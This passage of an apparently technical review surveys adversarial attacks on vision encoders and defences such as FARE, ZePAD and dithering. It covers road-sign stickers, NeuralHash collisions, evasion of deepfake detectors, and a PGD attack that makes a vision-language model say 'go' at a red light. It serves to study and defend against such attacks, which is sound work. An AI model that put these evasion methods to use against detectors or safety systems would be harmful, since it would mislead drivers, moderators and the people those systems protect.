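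DeACL was slightly more robust than AdvCL in the same kind of test. Its ResNet-18, evaluated with a linear probe on CIFAR-10, had about 80% clean accuracy, 54% under 20-step PGD and 45% under AutoAttack at 8/255.

Kowalczuk and colleagues used DeACL to harden a DINO encoder, which kept 73% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under an embedding attack but only 2% under a task attack. DeACL's training loss alone doesn't explain the 2%, since a small encoder trained with DeACL kept 45% under an attack on the complete classifier. But the small encoder had trained on CIFAR-10 at the full test budget, whereas the DINO encoder had trained on other data and at a smaller budget. A published encoder has to work on data its developer has never seen, so the DINO test is closer to normal use.

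FARE, which Schlarmann and colleagues introduced in 2024, hardens CLIP's image encoder with a single term:

min E[ max ‖f(x + δ) − f₀(x)‖² ],  with the maximum over all δ such that ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε.

Schlarmann and colleagues' loss compares the attacked image's embedding with the original CLIP's embedding of the clean image. The clean image is within the perturbation budget, so the same term also keeps its embedding close to the original. They fine-tuned CLIP for two passes over ImageNet, without the labels, at budgets of 2/255 and 4/255.

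FARE's purpose is to let developers replace the encoder in a finished system without retraining the rest. Let r be the largest distance that any perturbation within the budget can put between f's embedding and the original one. For a linear probe trained on the original embeddings, the lead of the correct category y over a wrong category k then changes by at most

‖w_y − w_k‖ · r.

If the correct category leads another by 2, the weight difference has length 1, and r is below 2, no perturbation within the budget can change the order of the two categories. This holds even if the encoder's developer doesn't know the probe or its categories. It isn't guaranteed in practice, because PGD may miss the perturbation that moves the embedding furthest, and r may be larger on images unlike those used for fine-tuning.

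Schlarmann and colleagues put the robust encoder into LLaVA and OpenFlamingo, two systems that combine CLIP's image encoder with a language model. In LLaVA, attacks that had made the system output text chosen by the attacker largely stopped working, even though the attacker had access to the new encoder. The language model needed no further training. FARE also kept more of CLIP's ordinary performance than an earlier method that fine-tuned CLIP with ImageNet's category names. The earlier method adapts CLIP to one set of categories, while FARE is designed only to preserve the embeddings.

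### Combining several encoders

*Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* (February 2026) describes ZePAD, a defence that uses three encoders. Two are public encoders pretrained with different self-supervised methods, which the developer fine-tunes on attacked images. The third is a SimCLR encoder trained only on the developer's own clean images. The fine-tuning uses labels, along with a second loss term that is meant to give attacked images the same pattern of distances from one another as clean ones.

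Each encoder has its own classifier, and ZePAD averages their outputs. If m is a classifier's highest confidence, its weight in the average is proportional to

m · e^(3(m − 0.5)).

If the three highest confidences are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.6, for example, the weights are 44%, 44% and 12%. The idea is that the third encoder's classifier is the most confident on clean images and the other two are more confident on attacked ones, so the weights favor the classifiers better suited to each kind of image. In a test on CIFAR-10, however, the formula raised average robust accuracy only slightly, from 75.8% with equal weights to 77.7%.

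Most experiments on ZePAD use AdvEncoder's universal perturbations at 10/255 against small ResNet-18 encoders. On STL10, with encoders pretrained on ImageNet, ZePAD raised average robust accuracy over eleven pretraining methods from 36% to 71%, and clean accuracy from 64% to 81%. The gain in clean accuracy is partly due to extra training, because ZePAD adapts two encoders to the task's images and trains a third on them, while the baseline seems to have used the public encoder unchanged. ZePAD also must run three encoders on every image.

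One experiment removed parts of ZePAD from a system built on a DINO encoder and tested it on animal photographs. The undefended system had 35.5% robust accuracy. Using three encoders without adversarial fine-tuning raised this to 59.4%, and the full method reached 74.7%. About three fifths of the gain came from adding encoders that the attacker hadn't used to compute the perturbation. This suggests that ZePAD works largely by making attacks transfer less well, and this protection may fail against an attacker who has all three encoders.

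The test that the paper calls white-box doesn't settle this, because it gives the attacker the two public encoders but not the one trained on local data. Average robust accuracy on STL10 was still 76% in that test. The main experiments don't include a fully informed attack, which would run PGD through all three encoders and the weighted average, computing a new perturbation for each image. The fine-tuning procedure is another reason for caution, since it computes the attacked images once, before training, instead of at every step.

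The comparison with other defences is also less favourable to ZePAD than it looks. On STL10 with a SimCLR encoder, ZePAD had 82% clean accuracy, while ordinary PGD training had 22%. Well-tuned PGD training should do far better, so this baseline was probably poor. Gen-AF, an earlier method for fine-tuning pretrained encoders, is a more credible baseline. It had 69% clean accuracy and 62% under AdvEncoder's attack, where ZePAD had 73%.

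### Filtering the image first

A developer who can't change the encoder can still change the image before it enters the encoder. *Dithering Defense* (Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues, May 2026) tested this with Floyd–Steinberg dithering, an old printing technique that imitates many shades with a few. It goes through the image pixel by pixel, rounds each colour value to the nearest of K levels, and spreads the rounding error over neighbouring pixels it hasn't processed yet, so the average brightness of an area stays roughly the same. Most of the better-performing settings then apply a blur to smooth out the dots.

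A simplified version on one row of pixels shows what happens to a perturbation. Let K be 3, with the levels 0, 127.5 and 255, and pass each rounding error entirely to the next pixel. Four pixels of brightness 62 become

0, 127.5, 0, 127.5.

If an attacker raises the first pixel by three levels to 65, it rounds up instead of down, and the row becomes

127.5, 0, 0, 127.5.

The dots have moved, but their average is the same. The attacker's small changes have become a rearrangement of much larger ones, and blurring mostly removes the effect of that rearrangement.

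The main experiments used DINOv2's small vision transformer with a perturbation budget of 3/255, much smaller than the usual 8/255. The attacker had access to the encoder and the task layer. SIA, which had also transferred best in the iBOT experiment, was the strongest of three attacks. The table shows results without an attack, under SIA computed without knowledge of the filter, and under the most damaging of several versions that accounted for the rounding. Dithering uses three levels per colour. Lower depth errors are better.

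| Filter | Classification accuracy (%) | Segmentation mIoU (%) | Depth error (m) | Image search, mean average precision (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.9 / 0.4 / – | 79.3 / 21.3 / – | 0.55 / 4.11 / – | 84.5 / 0.6 / – |
| Blur | 90.8 / 69.7 / 67.4 | 71.2 / 57.5 / 56.6 | 0.68 / 0.92 / 0.94 | 82.1 / 75.1 / 73.2 |
| Dithering | 91.7 / 75.2 / 69.3 | 73.0 / 60.8 / 57.2 | 0.59 / 0.87 / 0.96 | 77.1 / 72.0 / 67.6 |
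| Dithering and blur | 90.8 / 79.6 / 77.3 | 72.1 / 64.6 / 63.2 | 0.68 / 0.80 / 0.79 | 77.1 / 71.7 / 70.8 |

The filter strongly protects all four tasks against an attacker who doesn't know about it, without any new training. Blur alone provides most of this protection. Dithering adds about ten points in classification and seven in segmentation, but makes image search slightly worse. Both were more useful than strong denoising with a diffusion model, which resisted SIA but lowered clean classification accuracy to 80.6%.

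The defence seemed to work better with larger encoders. For image search under SIA, dithering without blur reached 72% with DINOv2 Small, 83% with Base and 89% with Large. The 89% is almost the same as the Large encoder's score on unfiltered clean images.

The attacks that took the rounding into account are much less convincing. Belousov and colleagues rounded the image during the attack, either at every step or at random in half of them, and passed the gradient through the rounding as if it weren't there. When they rounded at every step, the attack failed even on the undefended model, whose accuracy rose from 0.4% to 91.6%. They explain that constant rounding restricts the search too much. That setting therefore doesn't test the defence, and the reported worst cases depend almost entirely on the random setting.

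The attack, as described, also ignores the blur. Blurring is a weighted average with an exact gradient, so an informed attacker could include it at every step and look for smooth perturbations that survive it. In the table, blur alone kept 67% accuracy under the supposedly informed attack, which suggests that the attack didn't account for the blur. With dithering and blur, the depth error was slightly lower under the informed attack than under the uninformed one. An informed attacker can always use the uninformed attack, so a properly chosen worst case can't be weaker than that attack. The 77% classification accuracy is thus an upper bound, and a better attack might reduce accuracy considerably.

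Belousov and colleagues also tested PaliGemma, attacking only its SigLIP image encoder. On questions with answers other than yes, no or a number, SIA reduced accuracy from 77% to 33% without dithering and to 62% with it. On clean images, dithering lowered accuracy to 69% and reduced the captioning score by more than a fifth. They did not report an informed attack on this system.

FARE hardened CLIP's encoder against adversarial examples while keeping its embeddings close enough to the originals for LLaVA's language model to use. This is evidence against the argument that adversarially training PaliGemma's encoder would break the match between its embeddings and the language model, and so require retraining the whole system. The same procedure still needs to be tested on SigLIP, PaliGemma's encoder, but if it works, developers wouldn't have to dither every clean image.

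## What the attacks mean for deployed vision systems

Most of the attacks described so far assume that the attacker controls every pixel value the model receives, and many also assume that she has the model's weights. Both assumptions may be false for a deployed system. The attacker also needs a reason to compute a perturbation when a simpler trick might work. According to *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020), it was unclear how the standard research assumptions apply to vision models in real use. How they apply depends heavily on what the system is for.

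| Use | Control over the digital pixels | Knowledge of the model | Possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching uploaded photos against known illegal images | Full | Full, if the matching runs on the user's device | The image escapes detection |
| Detecting AI-generated images | Full, but the platform may compress the file | Often a public encoder with an unknown final layer | A fake passes as genuine |
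| Reading road signs from a car | None, only the sign's surface | A surrogate model | Mostly disruption |
| Inspecting products in a factory | None, without access to the camera's data | Often a public encoder | A defective part passes |
| An AI agent that reads a computer screen | Part of the screen, such as an advertisement | Sometimes a public encoder | The agent misreads the screen |

### What a camera does to a small perturbation

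An attacker has to print an 8/255 perturbation to put it on a road sign, and a camera then has to photograph it from a distance. A printer's colour errors can exceed the perturbation's eight brightness levels. Shade and the camera's exposure setting can shift pixel values by much more.

Distance may weaken the attack the most. Suppose the attacker computes the perturbation on a picture of the sign 224 pixels wide, and the sign is 25 pixels wide in the car's camera image. Each camera pixel then averages about 80 of the original ones. If the changes of +8 and −8 levels have independent signs, their average is typically about 8/√80, or 0.9 levels. Sensor noise and image compression can easily hide a change that small. The pattern also falls on different camera pixels in every frame as the car moves.

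In 2016, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio printed images with small adversarial perturbations, photographed them with a phone and found that many still fooled an ImageNet classifier. Their software cropped and straightened each photograph, but a car's vision system can't rely on getting images aligned this way. Perturbations made in a single large step survived better than those refined over many small steps.

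Physical attacks therefore usually drop the limit of eight levels and limit the area instead. A sticker can be pure black or white, but it covers only part of the object. People can see it, and it still counts as an attack because they recognise the stop sign underneath. To make the pattern work from different positions, the attacker maximises the average loss over many simulated photographs:

max E[ L(f(t(x + δ)), y) ],

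where t is a random change of angle, distance or brightness and δ is zero outside the sticker. This method is called expectation over transformation. It favours large, simple shapes, since fine detail disappears in many of the simulated photographs.

### Stickers on road signs

The best-known physical attack comes from *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* by Eykholt and colleagues (2018). They put black and white stickers that looked much like ordinary vandalism on a stop sign. They had the classifier's weights and optimised the pattern over pictures taken from different distances and angles, penalising colours a printer can't reproduce. The classifier labelled the sign "Speed Limit 45" in every lab picture and in 84.8% of the video frames from a moving car.

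That classifier was a small network that the researchers had trained, and it received pictures already cropped to the sign. A real car must first find the sign in the scene, and its manufacturer doesn't publish its model's weights. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claims the first successful physical attack on a commercial system, using altered speed-limit signs.

Wang, Xie and colleagues ran a much broader test in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025. They drove four popular car models from 2023 and 2024 at 5 mph past signs on the roof of a car park, on sunny afternoons. They used three published methods to make stickers meant to stop a car from noticing a stop sign or a 25 mph sign, and computed each attack separately on two public detectors. One car recognised both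 signs and the other three recognised one each, so they tested 30 combinations of car, sign, method and detector, three times each.

Every attempt failed in 28 of the 30 combinations, while the other two, both against the stop sign on the same car, succeeded every time. The overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% reported in the original papers against models not used to compute the attack. Results on research models also poorly predicted which method would fool a car. The method with the highest published rate, 89.8%, failed on all four cars, and one of the two successful combinations used the method with the lowest, 18.9%.

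The low success rate may have to do with how cars store the signs they detect. Wang and colleagues showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the place where it had stood. Three of the four cars still registered the sign. A sticker can hide a sign from such a car only if it works at every moment of the approach. If it had a 90% chance of working at each of ten independent moments, it would hide the sign for the whole approach only 35% of the time. Making a false sign appear is easier because one success is enough. If an attack had a 10% chance of working at each of ten independent moments, the car would register the false sign 65% of the time.

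When Wang and colleagues took this memory into account, some earlier attacks with reported success rates of roughly 50% to 90% fell to 6.6% or less, even when the attacker had full access to the model. But memory can't explain the results on the road, because the one car without it resisted every attack and the car that two attacks fooled had it. The cars' models may differ too much from the public detectors for the attacks to transfer reliably.

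Wang and colleagues tested only hiding attacks on the cars, so they didn't measure how well the easier kind of attack works. They estimate that their results apply to at least a third of the sign-recognition systems sold in the US in 2023. That figure is too high, because it counts every car sold under five brands, and they tested only one model from each of four brands. Still, the test is good evidence that an attacker can't expect a published sticker to work on whatever car drives past, although it may work reliably on a particular one.

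### Stripes that confuse stereo cameras

Some visible patterns fool a vision system without any computed perturbation. A stereo camera estimates depth by finding the same point in two pictures taken side by side. Nearer points shift further between the two pictures. If the cameras are a distance B apart and have a focal length of F pixels, a shift of d pixels corresponds to a depth of

Z = F·B / d.

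If a stereo system has a focal length of 1,000 pixels and its cameras are 0.2 metres apart, an object 10 metres away shifts by 20 pixels between the two images. If the object has stripes that repeat every 5 pixels, the system may match a stripe in one image to the neighbouring stripe in the other. It then measures a shift of 25 or 15 pixels and places the object at 8 or 13.3 metres.

A small, well-placed pattern can make an autonomous vehicle misjudge distance. *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (University of Florida, September 2026) describes how a team led by Sara Rampazzi projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. An autonomous vehicle's perception system judged part of the patterned vehicle to be closer than it was, by enough to trigger an automatic response such as braking. The team found this weakness in several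 sensors, conventional algorithms and AI models.

Rampazzi points out that the error can also occur naturally, for example with a striped fence, so it is a safety problem even without an attacker. Her team changed the conventional algorithms to recognise repeated patterns and avoid choosing a wrong depth, and modified the AI models to respond differently to such patterns. They tested the changes in simulation and on a real vehicle. The university's announcement includes no error rates. The team will present the study in November.

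### Uploaded images and NeuralHash

Small perturbations are much better suited to uploads, because the sender chooses every pixel value and the file reaches the model without being printed or photographed. With Apple's NeuralHash, the sender can also obtain a copy of the model, because it runs on the user's device.

NeuralHash is a perceptual hash, which turns an image into a short code that should stay the same if someone resizes or compresses the image. Apple announced it in 2021 as part of a plan to find known child sexual abuse images among iCloud uploads. Apple's *Expanded Protections for Children Technology Summary* describes how a device would compare each photo's hash with hashes supplied by child-safety organisations.

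NeuralHash first turns the image into an embedding of 128 numbers, using a small convolutional encoder trained with a self-supervised contrastive loss. A fixed matrix then defines 96 flat boundaries in the embedding space, and each bit of the hash records which side of one boundary the embedding is on. NeuralHash therefore works much like 96 linear probes on a frozen self-supervised encoder.

In *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing* (2021), Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues extracted both stages of the hashing system from a Mac and attacked 10,000 ImageNet pictures. Their gradient attack changed the hash of every picture, typically in about five steps. The largest change to any pixel value in a picture was, on average, about one brightness level (1/255) or less, far below 8/255.

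The number of boundaries helps explain why this was so easy, since crossing any one of the 96 changes the hash. Suppose an embedding has a 5% chance of lying very close to any given boundary. If the boundaries were independent, it would have a 1 − 0.95⁹⁶ = 99.3% chance of lying very close to at least one. A system could treat hashes that differ in a few bits as a match, but the attack still succeeded on every picture, with little visible damage, when it had to flip more than half of the bits.

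Giving a picture a chosen hash is harder because all 96 bits have to match. Struppek and colleagues hashed 20,580 photographs of dogs to stand in for the secret database, then tried to alter each picture to match the nearest of these hashes. They succeeded on 91% of pictures, but the largest change in each picture averaged at least five times the 8/255 limit. The changes were sometimes conspicuous patches of colour. An attacker could use such pictures to raise false alarms about an innocent person.

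Educated Guesswork's *What does the NeuralHash collision mean?* argued that the first published pair of images with the same hash didn't really change the situation. Apple's design would have required a minimum number of matches and a review of the images before any report to the authorities. These safeguards make false accusations less likely, but they don't catch images that the system fails to match.

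The hash also fails without a computed attack. Mirroring a picture changed 29% of the hash's bits on average. In *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions*, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel (2026) found unaltered photographs of different faces with identical hashes after about 65,000 evaluations. Finding such a match with an ideal 96-bit hash would take about 2⁴⁸, or 280 trillion, evaluations. Apple told the researchers that it had reproduced all their results and was investigating solutions. Apple had withdrawn its scanning plan after strong criticism, but the researchers report that NeuralHash is still on all Apple devices, for an undisclosed purpose.

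Other researchers are trying to strengthen such hashes. *Double Down on Defense* (2026) tests a method on eight of them, including NeuralHash. The method needs no retraining.

### Detectors of AI-generated images

A person who uploads a fake photograph also controls every pixel and gains if a detector accepts it. In *Evading Deepfake-Image Detectors with White- and Black-Box Attacks* (2020), Carlini and Farid attacked a leading detector of the time and measured its AUROC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen fake a higher "fake" score than a randomly chosen genuine image. Guessing gives an AUROC of 50%, and a perfect detector reaches 100%. An attack with full access to the detector cut the AUROC from 95% to 0.05% by changing only the lowest bit of the pixel values. An attack without access cut it to 22%.

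Newer detectors often put a small classifier on a frozen public encoder. Musso and colleagues attacked such detectors, and their perturbations succeeded much less often when computed on a different encoder from the detector's.

Even a modest rate of attack transfer may be enough to get a fake past a detector. If each altered fake has an independent 30% chance of passing, there is a 97% chance that at least one of ten will pass. An attacker who can see the detector's verdict can discard the failures and publish one that passed. An attacker who puts a sticker on a road sign can't select in this way, because the sticker has to work on whichever cars drive by.

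A social media platform usually resizes and compresses images before it checks them, which can weaken a fine perturbation. An attacker who knows roughly how the platform does this can include the same steps in her simulated transformations. She may not need a perturbation at all if she can find an image generator that the detector handles badly. She can also perturb a genuine but inconvenient photograph so that the detector labels it fake.

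### Factory inspection and a traffic light

Attackers can realistically have white-box access to a public encoder in more settings than they can control the pixels. In *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models*, Khan and Krawczyk (2025) attacked a system that uses a frozen DINOv2 encoder to look for defects in industrial products. The system stores the patch embeddings of a few pictures of intact products. To score a new picture, it measures the distance from each patch embedding to the nearest stored one and averages the largest 1% of these distances.

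The nearest stored embedding can change abruptly as the picture changes, so the gradient is too noisy for PGD. Khan and Krawczyk therefore trained a small network to take a patch embedding and predict its distance to the nearest stored one, then attacked that network instead. With four reference pictures per product, 20 steps of PGD at 8/255 lowered the AUROC on MVTec-AD, a standard collection of industrial images, from 97.5% to 25.8%. An AUROC below 50% means that intact products usually look more defective than damaged ones.

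The defence leaves the encoder unchanged. It scores the unshifted picture and seven copies randomly shifted by up to seven pixels, then takes the median score for each patch. The shifts misalign the perturbation with the transformer's grid of patches. A second small network moves altered embeddings back towards clean ones. The defended system's AUROC was 76.2% under the original attack and 67.1% under an attack that took the defence into account. At 67.1%, the system still ranks about a third of positive-negative pairs wrongly, which is too many for reliable inspection.

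It is less clear who would carry out this attack. A supplier who wants to pass off defective parts can alter the parts but not the camera's data. Someone who has broken into the factory's network could change the image, but could probably also replace it or overwrite the result. Khan and Krawczyk list physical perturbations as future work. Their experiment shows how fragile frozen DINOv2 features are in a practical task, but it is weaker evidence of the risk to factories.

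NVIDIA's *Updating Classifier Evasion for Vision Language Models*, a January 2026 article, gives a simpler demonstration. It uses PaliGemma 2, which has a SigLIP image encoder like the original PaliGemma. The picture shows a red traffic light, and the question is always "should I stop or go?" The attack uses PGD on the difference between the logits of "go" and "stop".

At step 4 of 20, the logit for "stop" was still 1.3 higher than the logit for "go". By step 8, "go" was ahead by 4.2, and at the end by 8.1. A softmax over just these two words would give "go" 99.97%. The log includes the logits but not how far the pixels moved, so this result can't be compared with other attacks at 8/255. The same method also made the model answer "eject". A classifier with only the categories "stop" and "go" could never give that answer, and the developer of the surrounding software may not have planned for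 it.

NVIDIA acknowledges that attackers rarely control every pixel of an image. It also shows a patch that covers only part of the picture, but warns that such patches depend on exact placement and lighting, so they need further optimisation to work as real stickers. An AI agent that works from screenshots is easier to attack with a patch, because an advertiser can supply the exact pixels of a banner and the agent receives it without a camera in between. Scaling and the rest of the page can still interfere.

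### One encoder behind many products

When many companies build on the same public encoder, one attack may work against all of them. An embedding attack doesn't depend on the task, so an attacker can develop it once and try it on products whose task layers she has never seen. She can therefore justify putting more effort into the attack than she could for a single target.

A backup detector also adds less protection when it shares an encoder with the first. Suppose a platform uses two detectors that each miss 10% of attacked images. If their errors are independent, only 1% of the images get past both, but if they use the same frozen encoder, they may miss nearly the same images, and up to 10% get past. Buying the detectors from different companies doesn't help if both companies downloaded the same encoder weights.

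Repairs can also be slow. A company that replaces the encoder may have to retrain every task layer, and a search engine must recompute the embeddings of its whole archive. A compatible replacement like FARE could avoid much of this work for every product that adopted it.

The size of the shared risk depends on how companies use the encoder. Full fine-tuning can stop many attacks computed on the public version, but companies that keep the encoder frozen get no such protection.

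### Whether real attackers use gradients

Attackers may have little reason to use any of these methods. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) argue that real attackers mostly use simple tactics and that it is reasonable for companies to give adversarial examples low priority. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, and found no evidence of an incident that involved adversarial examples or gradients.

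The researchers also obtained data from a security company's phishing detector, which uses deep learning to recognise fraudulent websites. In July 2022 alone, the detector was uncertain about 9,000 samples. The vast majority differed from anything in its training data. The researchers examined a small subset of the rest and found tricks that attackers have known for decades.

Real systems also contain more than one model. Facebook's spam detector has four layers, and the first ones are meant to block large-scale attacks, including those that rely on many queries. Deep learning is most useful in the last layer, which few events reach. Results are delayed, so an attacker may not learn which attempts failed or why. A white-box attack on the last model alone would be a poor test of the whole system.

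Apruzzese and colleagues think that researchers also measure an attacker's effort badly. In a 2021 contest to evade phishing detectors, the winning team used 320 queries but submitted its solution last. The third-place team used 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied only on their knowledge of phishing. The number of queries therefore doesn't measure the human time an attack takes, which may be the largest part of the effort.

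This is good evidence that simple tricks work, but weaker evidence that nobody uses gradients. The detector was uncertain about all 9,000 samples, so they would not include adversarial examples that made it confidently wrong, as successful ones often do. People also report only the incidents they notice, and small perturbations are hard to notice. Apruzzese and colleagues concede that real attackers may compute gradients, although nobody can yet prove that they do.

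Some products give attackers easy access to the model. Google's Chrome browser includes an image classifier for phishing pages, so anyone can obtain it. *A Good Fishman Knows All the Angles* (Miao, Feng and colleagues) showed that small visual changes got all 135 phishing pages in its test past the classifier, and that simple defences caught most of them again. Attackers also have white-box access to any frozen encoder that is free to download, though they may lack it for systems that detect network intrusions, as *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues.

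Attackers don't need gradients, either. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) points out that an attacker could choose changes at random and keep the best ones, much as Square Attack does with images. For a company, it is more useful to ask which successful attack is easiest. If mirroring a picture or using an unfamiliar image generator works, defending against PGD first would be a poor use of money. Blocking these easier attacks gives attackers more reason to try computed ones, which are easier to produce when the encoder is public.

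### NIST's taxonomy and the EU AI Act

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the current edition of its taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, in March 2025. The taxonomy provides common terms and non-binding guidance. It classifies adversarial examples as evasion attacks, which take place after training, and separates them from poisoning attacks on the training data and from privacy attacks. It also sorts attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, which can be white-box, black-box or gray-box.

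NIST names adversarial training, randomised smoothing and formal verification as the main defences against evasion that have proved resilient, and warns that they reduce accuracy or require more computation. The real-world cases NIST describes fit Apruzzese's argument fairly well. In one, people tried to get past a face-verification service by wearing masks or showing pictures of someone else.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. They must resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to change their use, outputs or performance by exploiting weaknesses. Where appropriate, developers must take measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for attacks. The article names adversarial examples and the poisoning of pretrained components, which is relevant to companies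 that build on a downloaded encoder.

The article sets no perturbation budget and no minimum robust accuracy. A single minimum for all uses would be hard to justify, since even the best CIFAR-10 classifiers fail on about a quarter of images at a budget of 8/255, and that budget has little relevance to a camera on the road. The appropriate level of robustness will depend on technical standards and on each system's risks. A developer could reasonably use several layers of checks instead of a hardened model.

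These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them in amendments known as the Digital Omnibus. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as certain kinds of biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. Article 15 mostly doesn't apply directly to cars, because the Act leaves them to the EU's separate vehicle-approval rules. Future rules under that system must take the Act's requirements into account.
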